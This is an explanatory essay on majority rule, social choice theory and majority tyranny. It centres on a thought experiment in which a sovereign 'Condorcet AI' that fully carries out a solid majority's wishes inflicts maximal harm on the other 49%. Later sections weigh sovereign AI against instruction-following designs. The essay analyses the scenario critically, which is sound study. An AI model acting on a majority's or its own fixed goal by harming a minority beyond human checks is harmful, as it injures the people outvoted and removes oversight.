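# Majority rule when an AI can fully carry out collective decisions

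## Majority rule, and the difference between deciding and carrying out

Under majority rule, a group choosing between two options takes the one that more than half of its voters prefer. Parliaments, company boards, clubs and referendums use it. Social choice theory, which covers majority rule, is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field in the eighteenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

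Human majorities seldom get everything they vote for. Coalitions break up, minorities trade their votes, winners settle for less than they could take, and people who resent a decision can make it hard to impose. A powerful AI that faithfully carried out whatever a majority preferred might remove several of these checks, though perhaps fewer than it first seems. Working out which ones requires distinguishing between choosing an option by vote and carrying it out, which people often blur when they talk about majorities.

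### Why majority rule appeals

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave a neat argument for majority rule by proving that it is the only rule that meets four modest conditions when a group chooses between two options. Casper Storm Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title, represents each voter's preference as 1 for option x, −1 for option y, or 0 for indifference. A decision rule turns the list of preferences into a single 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means a tie. Majority rule does this by checking whether the list has more 1s or more −1s.

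The four conditions are these:

- Decisiveness: every possible list of votes leads to exactly one result, ties included.
- Anonymity: only the votes matter, so if two voters swap ballots the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: neither option has a head start, so if every voter reverses, the result reverses.
- Positive responsiveness: if the group is tied or already favours x, and one voter moves towards x while nobody else moves, the group chooses x.

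The proof starts with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the two sides are equal, reversing every ballot leaves those numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. By neutrality, the result must also reverse, so it can only be a tie. Now suppose indifferent voters switch to x one at a time. By positive responsiveness, the first switch breaks the tie in favour of x, and later switches keep x the winner. So x wins whenever it has more votes than y, and by neutrality the same holds for y.

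Anonymity rules out dictatorship, because a dictator's ballot counts for more than anyone else's. A rule that declares a draw unless one side reaches 60% is anonymous and neutral, but it fails positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often leaves the draw in place. As Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains, requiring three fifths of the votes to pass new spending breaks neutrality, because a majority can block the spending but may not be able to pass it.

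The same article disputes how much follows from the theorem. It argues that a rule favouring one option over another needs a justification but sometimes has one, much as a person who tends to overeat may sensibly make it harder to say yes to food than to say no. That seems right, because May showed that anyone who departs from majority rule gives up at least one attractive condition, not that giving one up is always a mistake. Rousseau was willing to do so. According to the encyclopedia entry *Majority Rule*, he wanted important decisions to have more than a bare majority (one only just above half, such as 51 of 100) behind them unless time was short.

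### What a vote leaves out

In May's set-up, each voter counts as 1, 0 or −1. Somebody who mildly prefers x and somebody whose life depends on x both count as 1, so the calculation leaves out intensity, meaning how much an outcome matters to a person.

Suppose 100 people vote on a policy that would give 51 of them a benefit of 1 unit each and the other 49 a loss of 100 units each. If everyone votes for what is better for themselves, the policy passes 51 to 49. The gains total 51 units and the losses 4,900, for a net loss of 4,849. The vote would be the same if each loss were a hundredth of a unit or a million units.

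Adding up gains and losses like this assumes that different people's gains and losses can be compared on a common scale, which many economists and philosophers doubt. The example doesn't depend on precise measurement, though, because the winners' gains would have to be about 96 times as large as stated for the total to reach zero. It does depend on the 51 voting only in their own interest and staying together. If two of them changed sides, the policy would fail.

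When there are more than two options, there may be none that more than half of the voters rank first. The usual way to extend the idea of a majority to such cases is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority votes. An option can be the Condorcet winner even if few voters rank it first. Suppose 45 people rank A first, then B, then C; another 45 rank C first, then B, then A; and the remaining 10 rank B first. B beats A by 55 to 45, because the voters who rank C first prefer B to A. B also beats C by 55 to 45, because the voters who rank A first prefer B to C. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, although only a tenth of the voters rank it first.

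Some sets of preferences have no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When one exists, there is a strong case for calling it what "the majority wants", and Thomas Cederborg's Condorcet AI would pick it. This hypothetical AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. When the only choice is between a policy and no policy, the Condorcet winner is the option with more votes, which is the policy in the example of the 51 and the 49.

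### The old worry about majorities

Writers on democracy have long worried that the many would use their votes to plunder or persecute the few. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays written to win support for the United States Constitution, Madison described this as a problem of factions, by which he meant groups of citizens whose common passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the good of the whole. A minority faction is a nuisance that the rest can outvote, but popular government gives a majority faction the means to get its way. His plainest example was taxation, where every shilling the majority loads onto the minority is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". He did not expect conscience to restrain a majority much, because he thought moral and religious motives weaken as more people act together.

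Madison expected size and variety to prevent majority oppression. In a small society, a majority will often share one interest. A large republic contains so many trades, regions and sects that a majority is unlikely to have a common motive to invade other people's rights. Even if such a majority exists, its members will find it harder to discover their own strength and act together. *The Federalist 51* (1788), which both Madison and Alexander Hamilton claimed to have written, offers only one alternative, a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler. It rejects this alternative as precarious because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn on everybody.

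This is a prediction about how interests will divide in a large country, made before the proposed federal government existed to test it. It also depends on interests that cut across each other and shift. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* describes a legislature where they do not, because it has just two factions and the members of each agree on every question. The larger faction passes the laws its members want, and the smaller one cannot overturn them. Such a larger faction is a solid majority, meaning one so united that the minority cannot win over any part of it. The article's historical example is Georgia's race laws around 1930, whose stability was not a virtue.

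People who face a solid majority become a persistent minority, a group that loses on nearly every question it cares about because the same people keep outvoting it. *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville's study of the United States in the 1830s, explains why this differs from ordinary defeat. He wrote that American parties accepted the right of the majority because each hoped to use that right itself one day. Some minorities have no such hope, since they could join the majority only by giving up what is in dispute. His example was an aristocracy, which cannot become a majority and keep its privileges.

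John Stuart Mill gave examples that are more convincing today. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he asked readers to imagine a society divided between whites and blacks, Catholics and Protestants, or English and Irish, with either group in the majority. He doubted that the majority would treat the minority justly. He did think that justice mostly prevailed in a tolerably run society, because selfish interests usually conflict with one another, which lets the few people who care about the general good decide the outcome. But he was describing communities without strong antipathies of race, language or nationality, which excludes most of his own examples.

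None of these writers thought that losing a vote is an injustice. Mill says that the minority must give way in a deliberating body; he objects to electoral systems that leave it with no representatives at all. Tyranny must therefore mean something narrower than defeat. Here it means that a majority uses its power to impose a grave loss on a minority, in life, liberty, basic security or the means to live. The loss must also be out of all proportion to what the majority gains, and the minority must have no realistic way to escape or reverse it. Townspeople who wanted a library and got a swimming pool have only lost a vote. The 51 in the example are tyrants if the loss of 100 stands for a ruined livelihood or years in prison and the gain of 1 stands for a slightly lower tax bill.

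Under this definition, a majority can be tyrannical even when it follows correct procedure. Tocqueville separated tyranny from arbitrary power because a majority can oppress people entirely through law. It is hard to decide what counts as grave, and the classic writers were not neutral judges of it. Madison's examples of the "improper or wicked" projects that a majority might pursue were paper money, the cancelling of debts and the equal division of property, which mainly creditors and owners feared. Mill worried about heavy taxes on large incomes. A heavy tax can ruin people, but most taxes do not, and outvoting a rich minority on taxes is usually not tyranny.

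### Deciding and carrying out

May's theorem concerns which option a group selects, not how far anyone then carries it out. Madison's essay discusses both. He thought a majority faction could be stopped either by keeping its members from sharing the same passion or interest at the same time, or by making them unable to "concert and carry into effect schemes of oppression". A variety of interests mainly affects what the majority decides, while distance, distrust and poor communication limit its ability to carry out the decision.

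Tocqueville distinguished centralised government, which makes the general laws, from centralised administration, which handles the details, and he found that America had almost no centralised administration, though its government was centralised. In New England, as he describes it, a state that wanted taxes relied on a town's assessor to fix them, its collector to gather them and its treasurer to pass the money on. This was slow and awkward, but it also meant that a majority that had passed an oppressive law had to entrust it to local officers whom it often could not control. Tocqueville called the townships and counties "concealed break-waters" and thought they would protect people's liberty even after such a law had passed. He expected freedom to disappear from the New World if the majority ever got into the habit of carrying out its own commands down to the details of private life.

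He was not consistent about this, since one chapter earlier he had described American officials as the majority's passive agents and said that it had complete control over both making and executing the law. Perhaps he meant local majorities in one chapter and the national majority in the other. Officials are also not the only people who carry out a majority's will. Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that society can execute its own mandates without law, through disapproval and exclusion, and he thought this was harder to escape than many kinds of political oppression. Relying on other people's cooperation therefore restrains a majority when those people are reluctant but strengthens it when they are zealous.

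The example of the 51 and the 49 shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that reluctant officials apply the policy only halfway, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. The vote is still 51 to 49, but the total is now minus 2,424.5 instead of minus 4,849. If there is also an enforcement cost, meaning the burden on those who impose a decision of overcoming refusal, evasion and revolt, the policy may no longer be worthwhile even for its supporters, who stand to gain only 51 between them.

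Under full implementation, a collective decision takes effect completely, with no enforcement cost and no dependence on human cooperation. No human government has come close to this. Tocqueville thought that none could, because no central power can attend to every detail of a great nation's life. He wrote that "such vigilance exceeds the powers of man", but this is a claim about human administrators and might not hold for a machine.

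A sovereign AI is a powerful AI that acts on a fixed goal of its own without waiting for instructions. No such AI exists, but the idea is useful because it lets us assume that collective decisions are fully carried out and ask what would still protect a minority. A sovereign AI need not follow a majority, since its goal could be anything, and a sufficiently powerful obedient AI could also carry out decisions fully. The arguments about majority rule concern a sovereign AI whose fixed goal is to do what most people prefer, so that it fully carries out what the majority wants.

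Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, has a similar division of labour. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of how to encode values in a system from the normative problem of which values to encode, and asks how to choose those values without some people imposing their views on others. To assume full implementation is to assume that the technical problem is solved. Gabriel doubts that the two problems are fully independent. The methods engineers use may make some values easier to build in than others, and he suspects that rights, which forbid certain treatment of a person whatever the total benefit, may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a score. If he is right, the way an AI carries out decisions could favour some decisions over others, and protections for minorities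 may be among the harder things to build.

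## The argument that an AI following the majority would give it everything

Thomas Cederborg, who writes on the online forum LessWrong about which goals an AI should have, devised a thought experiment about what could happen to a minority if an AI fully carried out the majority's decisions. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), which he wrote with Chi, gives a short version, and his *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (January 2025) gives a longer one. An alignment target is the goal that designers try to give an AI.

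Cederborg defines a Condorcet AI as any powerful AI that picks the Condorcet winner according to the extrapolated wishes of billions of people (what they would want with more knowledge and thought). In his thought experiment, 51% of these people form a solid majority and agree that, all else equal, it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The majority barely cares about this, while the 49% would do almost anything to avoid it. Cederborg concludes that any Condorcet AI would hurt the 49% as much as it could.

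### Why the result follows

The options in this vote are complete plans for what the AI will do, not laws or candidates. The majority's favourite plan, X, includes as much harm to the 49% as the AI can manage, along with everything else the majority wants. X includes the harm because the majority slightly prefers a world with it to an otherwise identical world without it.

Everyone in the majority prefers X to every other plan, so X beats each one by at least 51 to 49, even a plan that would leave the minority in peace. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet AI has to pick it.

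In *Voting Theory Introduction*, Garrabrant (2022) states the Condorcet criterion in terms of a voter drawn at random. If the voter prefers an option to each alternative, taken separately, with probability above 1/2, that option is the Condorcet winner and the voting system must choose it with probability 1. X is the Condorcet winner here, because the voter prefers it to each rival with probability at least 0.51. Garrabrant adds that all voting systems that meet the criterion agree whenever a Condorcet winner exists. Switching from one of these systems to a more sophisticated one that also meets the criterion would therefore not help the 49%.

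The proof requires the majority to share only a first choice, not to agree about everything. This is hardly a weaker condition, though, when the first choice is a plan for the whole world. In a population of eight billion, more than four billion people would have to share it. A first choice must also exist. If the AI could always find a slightly more harmful plan, each plan would lose to the next and there would be no Condorcet winner. But an AI with finite resources probably has only finitely many plans that differ in ways people care about, so this exception is unlikely to protect anyone from the majority's plan.

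Garrabrant also proposed a lottery version of the Condorcet criterion, which might seem to offer more protection because it takes some account of how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Voters compare each option with lotteries over the options as well as with the other options. If an option beats all of these, the rule must choose it with certainty.

The lottery version can give a different result from the ordinary one. In the earlier example with three options, B is the Condorcet winner although only 10 of the 100 voters rank it first. Suppose each of the other 90, who split evenly between A and C, values their first choice at 1, B at 0.1 and their last choice at 0. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each of them, so it beats B by 90 to 10. B still beats A and C separately, but the lottery version no longer requires the group to choose it. The result now depends on how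 much people like each option, although each person still has only one vote in each comparison.

Allowing lotteries makes no difference when a majority is united behind one plan, X. Suppose that X is worth 1 to each member of the majority and every other plan is worth less than 1. A lottery that gives X with probability p is then worth p plus (1 − p) times something smaller than 1, which is less than 1 unless p is 1. The whole majority therefore prefers X for certain to any lottery, and X wins by 51 to 49.

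A rule that sometimes chooses at random can have the same problem. Maximal lotteries are one family of such rules, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains through a game between two players. Each player names an option, and the player whose option more voters prefer wins the difference in votes. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing, possibly at random, that does not lose on average whatever the other player does. A player who always names X wins at least 51 − 49 = 2 votes against anyone who names something else, so the only maximal lottery is to choose X with certainty.

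### The same voting rule with different options

Ordinary politics uses majority votes too, and a 51% majority seldom destroys everyone else. Cederborg points out that the Condorcet criterion comes from the study of elections, in which people elect others to offices limited by constitutions and by formal and informal checks. No one there can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without losing or risking anything. He thinks a narrow majority that had only a weak wish to persecute the minority would not vote for a policy that led to civil war. Cederborg and Chi accept that minorities are oppressed in ordinary politics, but say it contains nothing as extreme as this case.

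In the example of the 51 and the 49, suppose that the policy is persecution, which gives each of the 51 a benefit of 1 but also brings a 10% risk of a civil war in which everyone would lose 50. The expected loss from the war is 5 each, so persecution now leaves each member of the majority 4 worse off. Everyone prefers to leave the minority alone, so that option is the Condorcet winner.

A powerful AI adds a third option that no human government could offer, which is to carry out the persecution with no chance of resistance. This option is worth 1 to each of the 51. It beats leaving the minority alone by 51 to 49, and it beats the risky kind of persecution unanimously, since even the victims would rather not have a war as well. Everyone's values and the voting rule are the same as before.

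A majority with so little to gain is easy to deter. In this example, any risk of civil war above 2% would deter it, because 2% of 50 is 1. If the members hated the minority so much that persecution was worth 40 to each, they would accept a risk of up to 80%. Because the majority's wish is so mild, Cederborg's conclusion is more shocking but also more fragile, since almost any remaining downside would lead the majority to drop the idea.

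### The five premises

The argument therefore depends on more than the definition of a Condorcet winner. It needs five premises, which Cederborg does not list in this form:

1. One solid majority exists.
2. This majority needs nothing that the minority could withhold or trade.
3. It has no other reason to hold back, such as conscience, sympathy or fear of what might happen to it later.
4. Carrying out the decision costs it nothing.
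5. The AI always picks the Condorcet winner.

Under premises 1 and 5, the AI chooses the majority's favourite option, whatever it is. If the majority most wanted a world in which everyone flourished, a Condorcet AI would create that instead. Premises 2 to 4 explain why people with only a slight wish to hurt others would rank the most extreme plan first. If one of these three is false, the 51% may still get whatever they rank first, but they may no longer want to hurt the minority.

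Cederborg and Chi say that solid majorities matter much less when nobody is extrapolating people's wishes. Cederborg expects more of these majorities under an AI because extrapolation and clever AIs would affect how people coordinate, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that thinking longer makes people agree. It might make them agree about only some things. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page about a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that nearly everyone might still want not to be turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. When the majority barely cares about hurting the minority, even a minor disagreement could give some members of the majority a reason to change sides.

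Whether a majority would want to hurt anyone is a separate question. Cederborg thinks that many people value hurting others for its own sake, and mentions the view that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. That belief is weak evidence about what these people would ask an AI to do, since someone can believe in divine punishment without wanting to inflict it. Extrapolation might also remove some of the ill will. Arbital's example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be talked out of it in a long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations. Nobody has extrapolated a person's wishes in this sense, so it is hard to know how often this would work.

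The minority can lose badly even if nobody wishes it harm. In the example of the 51 and the 49, the majority might want a small benefit that happens to ruin the others, and a Condorcet AI would still provide it. But the AI would have no reason to hurt the 49 as much as possible, and the majority would have no reason to object if the AI could provide the same benefit harmlessly. So greed can produce the tyranny in the running example, but the worst outcome in Cederborg's version requires at least a little malice.

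Some familiar voting systems do not always pick the Condorcet winner, so the fifth premise matters too. The Borda count, for example, gives an option no points for each voter who ranks it last, one point for each who ranks it second to last, and so on. Suppose that 51 people rank X first, a peaceful plan Y second and a third plan last, while 49 people rank Y first and X last. Y wins with 149 points to X's 102, although X would beat Y by 51 to 49 in a direct vote.

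Cederborg also considered making the majority less certain of winning, by having people's representatives negotiate as if chance would settle the vote. He thinks this would make a majority that barely cares back down at once, but would give too much power to people who want to hurt others. More broadly, he argues that any AI that does what a group wants will deny individuals a meaningful say in what the AI wants for them.

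### Would anyone build such an AI?

Cederborg asks what would happen if a project succeeded in building the AI it was aiming for. He gives no probability that a solid majority of this kind will exist, or that anyone will build a Condorcet AI. In a comment on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, he compares his argument to telling revolutionaries that a terrorist group would seize power if they overthrew the government. They would have a reason to reconsider even if their revolution had little chance of success.

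Some people have proposed AIs that follow majorities in a looser sense. Elon Musk advocated a "majority vote AI" in a tweet, according to Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models with maximal lotteries, partly because the standard method can fail to respect majority preferences, but it doesn't propose putting an AI in charge of the world. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is closer to a sovereign AI, since it would act on people's extrapolated wishes to the extent that those wishes agree. But it is "not necessarily a majority vote", according to Arbital, because a few people with a strong preference might outweigh many with a weak one.

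In the first reply to Cederborg's 2025 post, a commenter says that developers are unlikely to choose any target of this kind for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The commenter expects them to build an AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Herd (2024) makes the case at more length in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, arguing that designers of such an AI do not have to specify human values precisely and can treat it as a collaborator in keeping it aligned. A later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, describes instruction-following as the main target that developers already use and adds that they also prefer it because it lets them stay in control.

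Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and call an AI that optimises humanity's aggregate preferences politically infeasible. They argue that every developer with a realistic chance of building one has incentives not to. Even developers with a social mission have to raise money and obey their home governments. They also warn that such an AI would concentrate immense power, and think a tyranny of its creators' values is the more likely result. They would prefer many AI systems that follow norms negotiated by the people with a stake in them.

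They focus mainly on an AI that adds up everyone's preferences, but the point about incentives also applies to one that holds majority votes. If they are right, a minority has less to fear from an AI that serves the majority than from one that serves whoever built it.

Cederborg answers that an instruction-following AI does not rule out a sovereign AI, because it could be a step towards one. He notes that the people who build AI might not decide what to build. A coalition of governments strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause on AI development might also be able to choose a sovereign AI to launch later. Arbital supports part of this answer. It recommends first building a limited AI for specific tasks, and suggests coherent extrapolated volition only as a possible target for the second AI. The commenter agreed with nearly all of Cederborg's answer but thought a pause very unlikely.

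People might launch a sovereign AI in a hurry. In one of Cederborg's scenarios, from the comments on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a limited AI shuts down all unauthorised AI projects and lets voters launch a sovereign AI by a two-thirds majority in a referendum. Most people favour one proposal, but public opinion is steadily turning against it. Its supporters had planned to study it for a long time, but they may launch it early because they could soon lose the votes they need. People who expect to lose their majority have a reason to treat their opponents well in ordinary politics, but a sovereign AI could make their preferences permanent, which gives them a reason to act while they still can.

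A comment on *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target* suggests that fear of misuse might also lead someone to try to build a sovereign AI soon after AGI arrives, if instruction-following AIs were spreading and seemed likely to cause a disaster. But a commenter on Cederborg and Chi's post expects governments and armed forces to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly, even to an AI that shared their values.

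Cederborg's answer rebuts the claim that instruction-following AI makes his argument irrelevant, but it is much less convincing as a reason to expect a Condorcet AI in particular. Whoever controlled the first powerful AI would have the same incentives to put their own values into the second. Rival governments might settle on a voting rule because none of them would accept the others' values, but they might also give each government a veto or decide not to build a sovereign AI.

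The argument may matter more for obedient AI than this dispute suggests. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* lists an open question about how an instruction-following AI should handle conflicting instructions from a group in charge of it. Such a group could easily decide to settle disagreements by majority vote. If the AI could fully carry out the result, a solid majority could then get everything it voted for, even though nobody had built a sovereign AI. The majority's orders would reflect what people actually wanted at the time, not what an AI thought they would want after more reflection. A later vote could change those orders if the majority had left the minority alive and able to vote.

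## Shifting coalitions and why majorities break up

The 49 in the running example need only two people from the other side to block the policy. Cederborg's argument therefore depends heavily on its first premise, that a solid majority exists and stays together. In ordinary politics, majorities often break up, partly because the people left out can usually offer some members of the majority a better deal.

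### Dividing 100 units among three groups

Suppose three groups of equal size vote on how to divide 100 units of money, and each group wants as much as possible for itself. The division (60, 40, 0) gives 60 to the first group, 40 to the second and nothing to the third.

- (60, 40, 0) loses to (0, 60, 40), because the second and third groups both gain.
- (0, 60, 40) loses to (40, 0, 60), because the first and third groups both gain.
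- (40, 0, 60) loses to (60, 40, 0), because the first and second groups both gain.

Each vote passes two groups to one, and the last vote restores the original division. This is a majority cycle, so none of the three divisions is a Condorcet winner. At every step, the group that had 60 ends up with nothing.

Adding more options doesn't end the cycling. Under any division, at least one group has something that the other two can vote to take and share. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0).

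An excluded group can always offer a member of the majority a better deal. If two of three groups share everything, at least one of them has half or less. The excluded group can offer that group slightly more and keep the rest, which leaves both better off. Law & Liberty gives an example in which three factions each pay a third of a tax until two of them agree to pay a sixth each and leave two thirds to the other. The loser then offers one of the winners a better deal, and so on.

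A majority of 51 can break up in the same way. Suppose 51 people out of 100 plan to share 100 units equally, about 1.96 each, and leave the other 49 with nothing. A rival plan gives 10 units each to two members of the majority and divides the remaining 80 among the 49, who get about 1.63 each. The two defectors and the 49 all prefer the rival plan, so it wins by 51 to 49.

The rival plan also leaves out 49 people, though different ones. Shifting coalitions give each losing group a way back into the majority, but there are still losers. The shifting also depends on people caring mainly about their own share, on credible offers, and on a prize that can be split into portions of any size.

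### How far majority cycles reach

Money is an easy case because everyone wants more of it. McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) shows that cycles can spread much further. Its result applies to policies that differ in at least two ways, such as the level of taxes and the size of the army. Each policy is a point on a map, with taxes increasing from west to east and the size of the army from south to north. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it.

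*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains that, with an odd number of voters, if every policy can be beaten by another, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy on the map to any other. Somebody who controlled the agenda and knew what everyone wanted could therefore steer honest voters to almost any result, including one that they all like less than the starting policy. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

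An unbeaten policy requires a rare balance among voters' favourite policies. In the standard case, one voter's favourite is the unbeaten policy itself, and the other voters form pairs whose favourites lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it. A slight change in one voter's favourite usually destroys this balance. Every policy then loses to some other policy further from the centre of the voters' favourites, so a series of votes can move policy outwards step by step. Once it has moved far enough, the latest policy loses to the one that started the series, which completes a cycle.

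McKelvey's 1979 theorem assumes that no two people's preferences coincide, even over a small region of the map. A majority whose members have the same preferences breaks this condition, and their shared favourite beats every other point, so the theorem does not rule out Cederborg's majority. It does suggest that when people differ on several questions at once, a Condorcet winner will be unusual unless more than half of them want exactly the same thing.

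Policy in real legislatures is more stable than the theorem might suggest. How far one vote can move policy outwards depends on how far the voters are from perfect balance. If they are nearly balanced, the distance is small, and reaching an extreme policy would take many votes, with proposals jumping back and forth across the map. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre, because moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away.

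Procedure can also help prevent cycles. A legislature that votes on taxes and the army separately can settle each at the level preferred by the median member on that issue, who has equal numbers of members on either side. A majority might prefer a package that changed both, but a rule against unrelated amendments can keep it from coming to a vote. We therefore know from cycles that a majority can break up, but not how often it will.

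### Whether cycles protect minorities

William Riker, who introduced cycles to political scientists, thought they undermined the idea of a popular will. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard 2014) quotes his conclusion that a collective choice may be as much "an artifact of morally imperfect methods" as a reflection of what people want. For example, if the groups vote honestly, first between two of the three divisions of 100 units and then between the winner and the third, the division held back until last always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore decides who gets 60 units.

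Nicholas Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He noticed that political scientists credited the stability of democracies to essentially the same patterns of opinion that make majority choices unstable. People who lose today can hope to join a different majority tomorrow, so they have a reason to keep taking part. Grofman and Uhlaner restate his suggestion as a link between two kinds of stability, in which people are more willing to accept the basic rules when no outcome is secure.

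*Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller 1992) gives a short proof of part of this argument. Suppose that one voter would be on the losing side in every possible vote between two options. The majority's ranking would then be the reverse of that voter's ranking. A person's ranking has no cycles, and neither does its reverse. So if the majority's preferences contain a cycle, no voter loses every vote.

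This rules out total defeat, but not tyranny. A voter who wins one comparison is not a permanent loser by Miller's definition, even if neither option in that comparison had a chance of being chosen. A minority that wins every vote about swimming pools could still lose every vote about prison. The hope of joining a later majority protects people more, but only if they can survive until then and the loss can still be reversed.

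Riker and Miller disagree about whether cycles are good, but both their arguments depend on cycles being fairly common. Early calculations, which treated every possible ranking of the options as equally likely, made cycles look almost unavoidable. Under that assumption, a cycle becomes more probable as voters or options are added, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that later work changed the assumptions slightly and got a very different result, in which cycles may become rather rare when some voters are indifferent between options or groups of voters have similar preferences.

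Real majority cycles are hard to identify because elections seldom record full rankings. One likely case is Romania's 2009 presidential election, which Traian Basescu won in a runoff against Mircea Geoana by 50.33% to 49.66%. Warren D. Smith used polls that matched the leading candidates in pairs, and Kurrild-Klitgaard describes his results. Majorities seem to have preferred Crin Antonescu to Basescu, Basescu to Geoana, and Geoana to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99%, but he published the analysis only online, and it depends on campaign polls.

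The evidence on how often cycles occur weakens both arguments on broad questions where many people think alike. It matters less when selfish groups divide money, because majorities in the three-group example cycle whatever else people believe. Miller's argument is therefore strongest for the taxes and spending that worried Madison, and weaker for religion or national identity. But shifting majorities have a drawback even on taxes and spending. As Law & Liberty points out, Madison complained in *The Federalist 62* that prudent merchants would not risk their money on new ventures if the law might change before they finished.

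Some political scientists go further than Miller and argue that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any rule that requires a larger majority. They imagine people choosing a voting rule before they know which group they will belong to, and ask how bad an outcome each person could be stuck with. Under majority rule, a person can overturn an outcome by finding enough partners to form just over half of the voters. With a higher threshold, fewer coalitions are large enough to do this, so a person could be stuck with any of the same outcomes and possibly others. The worst of these is therefore at least as bad as the worst under majority rule.

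Suppose the three groups have settled on (60, 40, 0). Under majority rule, the group with nothing can offer the group with 40 a better deal in return for its support. If any change needs unanimous consent, the group with 60 can refuse forever. High thresholds have had a similar effect in practice. Opponents of civil rights laws in the United States Senate used the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill by prolonging debate.

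The argument is correct within limits, but it depends on where people start. If the groups begin with an equal split, a unanimity requirement would stop anyone from replacing it with (60, 40, 0). The freedom to look for partners is also useless if nobody is willing to become one. Under majority rule, 49 people facing a solid majority of 51 can be stuck with the majority's favourite policy. A threshold of 60 votes would let them block it, which would help them greatly if the status quo was tolerable.

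The small democracies of the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Norway offer some support for the more optimistic view. Their legislatures decide most things by simple majority and face few outside checks. Different combinations of parties have governed, and parties outside the government have kept some influence through committees. None of these countries is known for instability. But they also elect legislators by proportional representation and are rich and fairly peaceful, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from the voting rule.

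### When a majority holds together

A majority is much easier to break up if its members disagree about other things. Suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, and 60% of voters are in the majority on each. If the same people make up both majorities, 60% of voters get their way on both questions and 40% on neither. If instead views on the two questions are unrelated, so that the divisions are cross-cutting, 36% get their way on both, 48% on one and only 16% on neither.

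The average voter gets their way 60% of the time whether the divisions among voters coincide or are unrelated, but the victories are shared more equally when they are unrelated. The difference grows with the number of questions. With five questions, 40% of voters would still lose every time if the divisions coincided, compared with about 1% if they were unrelated.

Cross-cutting divisions also let two minorities join forces by trading votes. Suppose that, in the second case, a package gives the minority its way on both questions. The 16% who are outvoted on both support it, and the 36% who are in both majorities oppose it. The remaining 48% are outnumbered on only one question, and the package passes if more than about 71% of them care most about that one. Miller shows that a coalition of minorities always fails once voters in the majority on both questions make up more than half of the electorate,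 as they do when the same 60% are in the majority on everything.

A single dominant line of division can lead to moderate policy, but it threatens minorities if most people are at one end of it. Suppose policies differ only in how far left or right they are, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own position. Then there are no cycles, and the median voter's favourite policy beats all the others. If many people are in the middle, this produces a moderate policy that few people will find intolerable. Miller proves that somebody can lose every vote in this setting only if the median voter's favourite is at one end of the scale. In that case, more than half of the voters share that favourite and agree on everything else, so they form a permanent majority.

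Northern Ireland came close to having a permanent majority from 1921 to 1972, while it had its own parliament. About two thirds of the population were Protestant, and most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Most of the Catholic third were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. Religion, national identity and party loyalty largely coincided, and the Ulster Unionist Party formed every government. Nationalists were a persistent minority with no realistic prospect of winning an election.

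The main question, whether Northern Ireland would belong to the United Kingdom, could not be divided like money. Jobs and houses could have been shared, though, and Protestant workers and landowners had plenty of reasons to disagree about them. Yet few unionists changed sides, perhaps because splitting the party seemed to endanger the union itself. If so, an aim that could not be divided held the majority together even on unrelated questions.

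The unionist government also strengthened this division. In 1929 it abolished proportional representation for elections to the Northern Ireland parliament, which hurt smaller parties, such as Labour, that might have divided voters along other lines. Some of the worst treatment happened under minority rule. In Derry, most residents were Catholic, but unionists drew the wards so that they controlled the city council. Serious violence followed the civil rights protests of the late 1960s. The British government suspended the parliament in 1972, so one-party rule ended through outside intervention rather than a shift in the majority.

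The US Supreme Court recognised the same danger in a footnote to the 1938 *Carolene Products* case, which suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for closer judicial scrutiny. Law & Liberty interprets this as protection for groups that cannot form coalitions with others to overturn oppressive laws, which implies that courts should step in when majorities are too stable.

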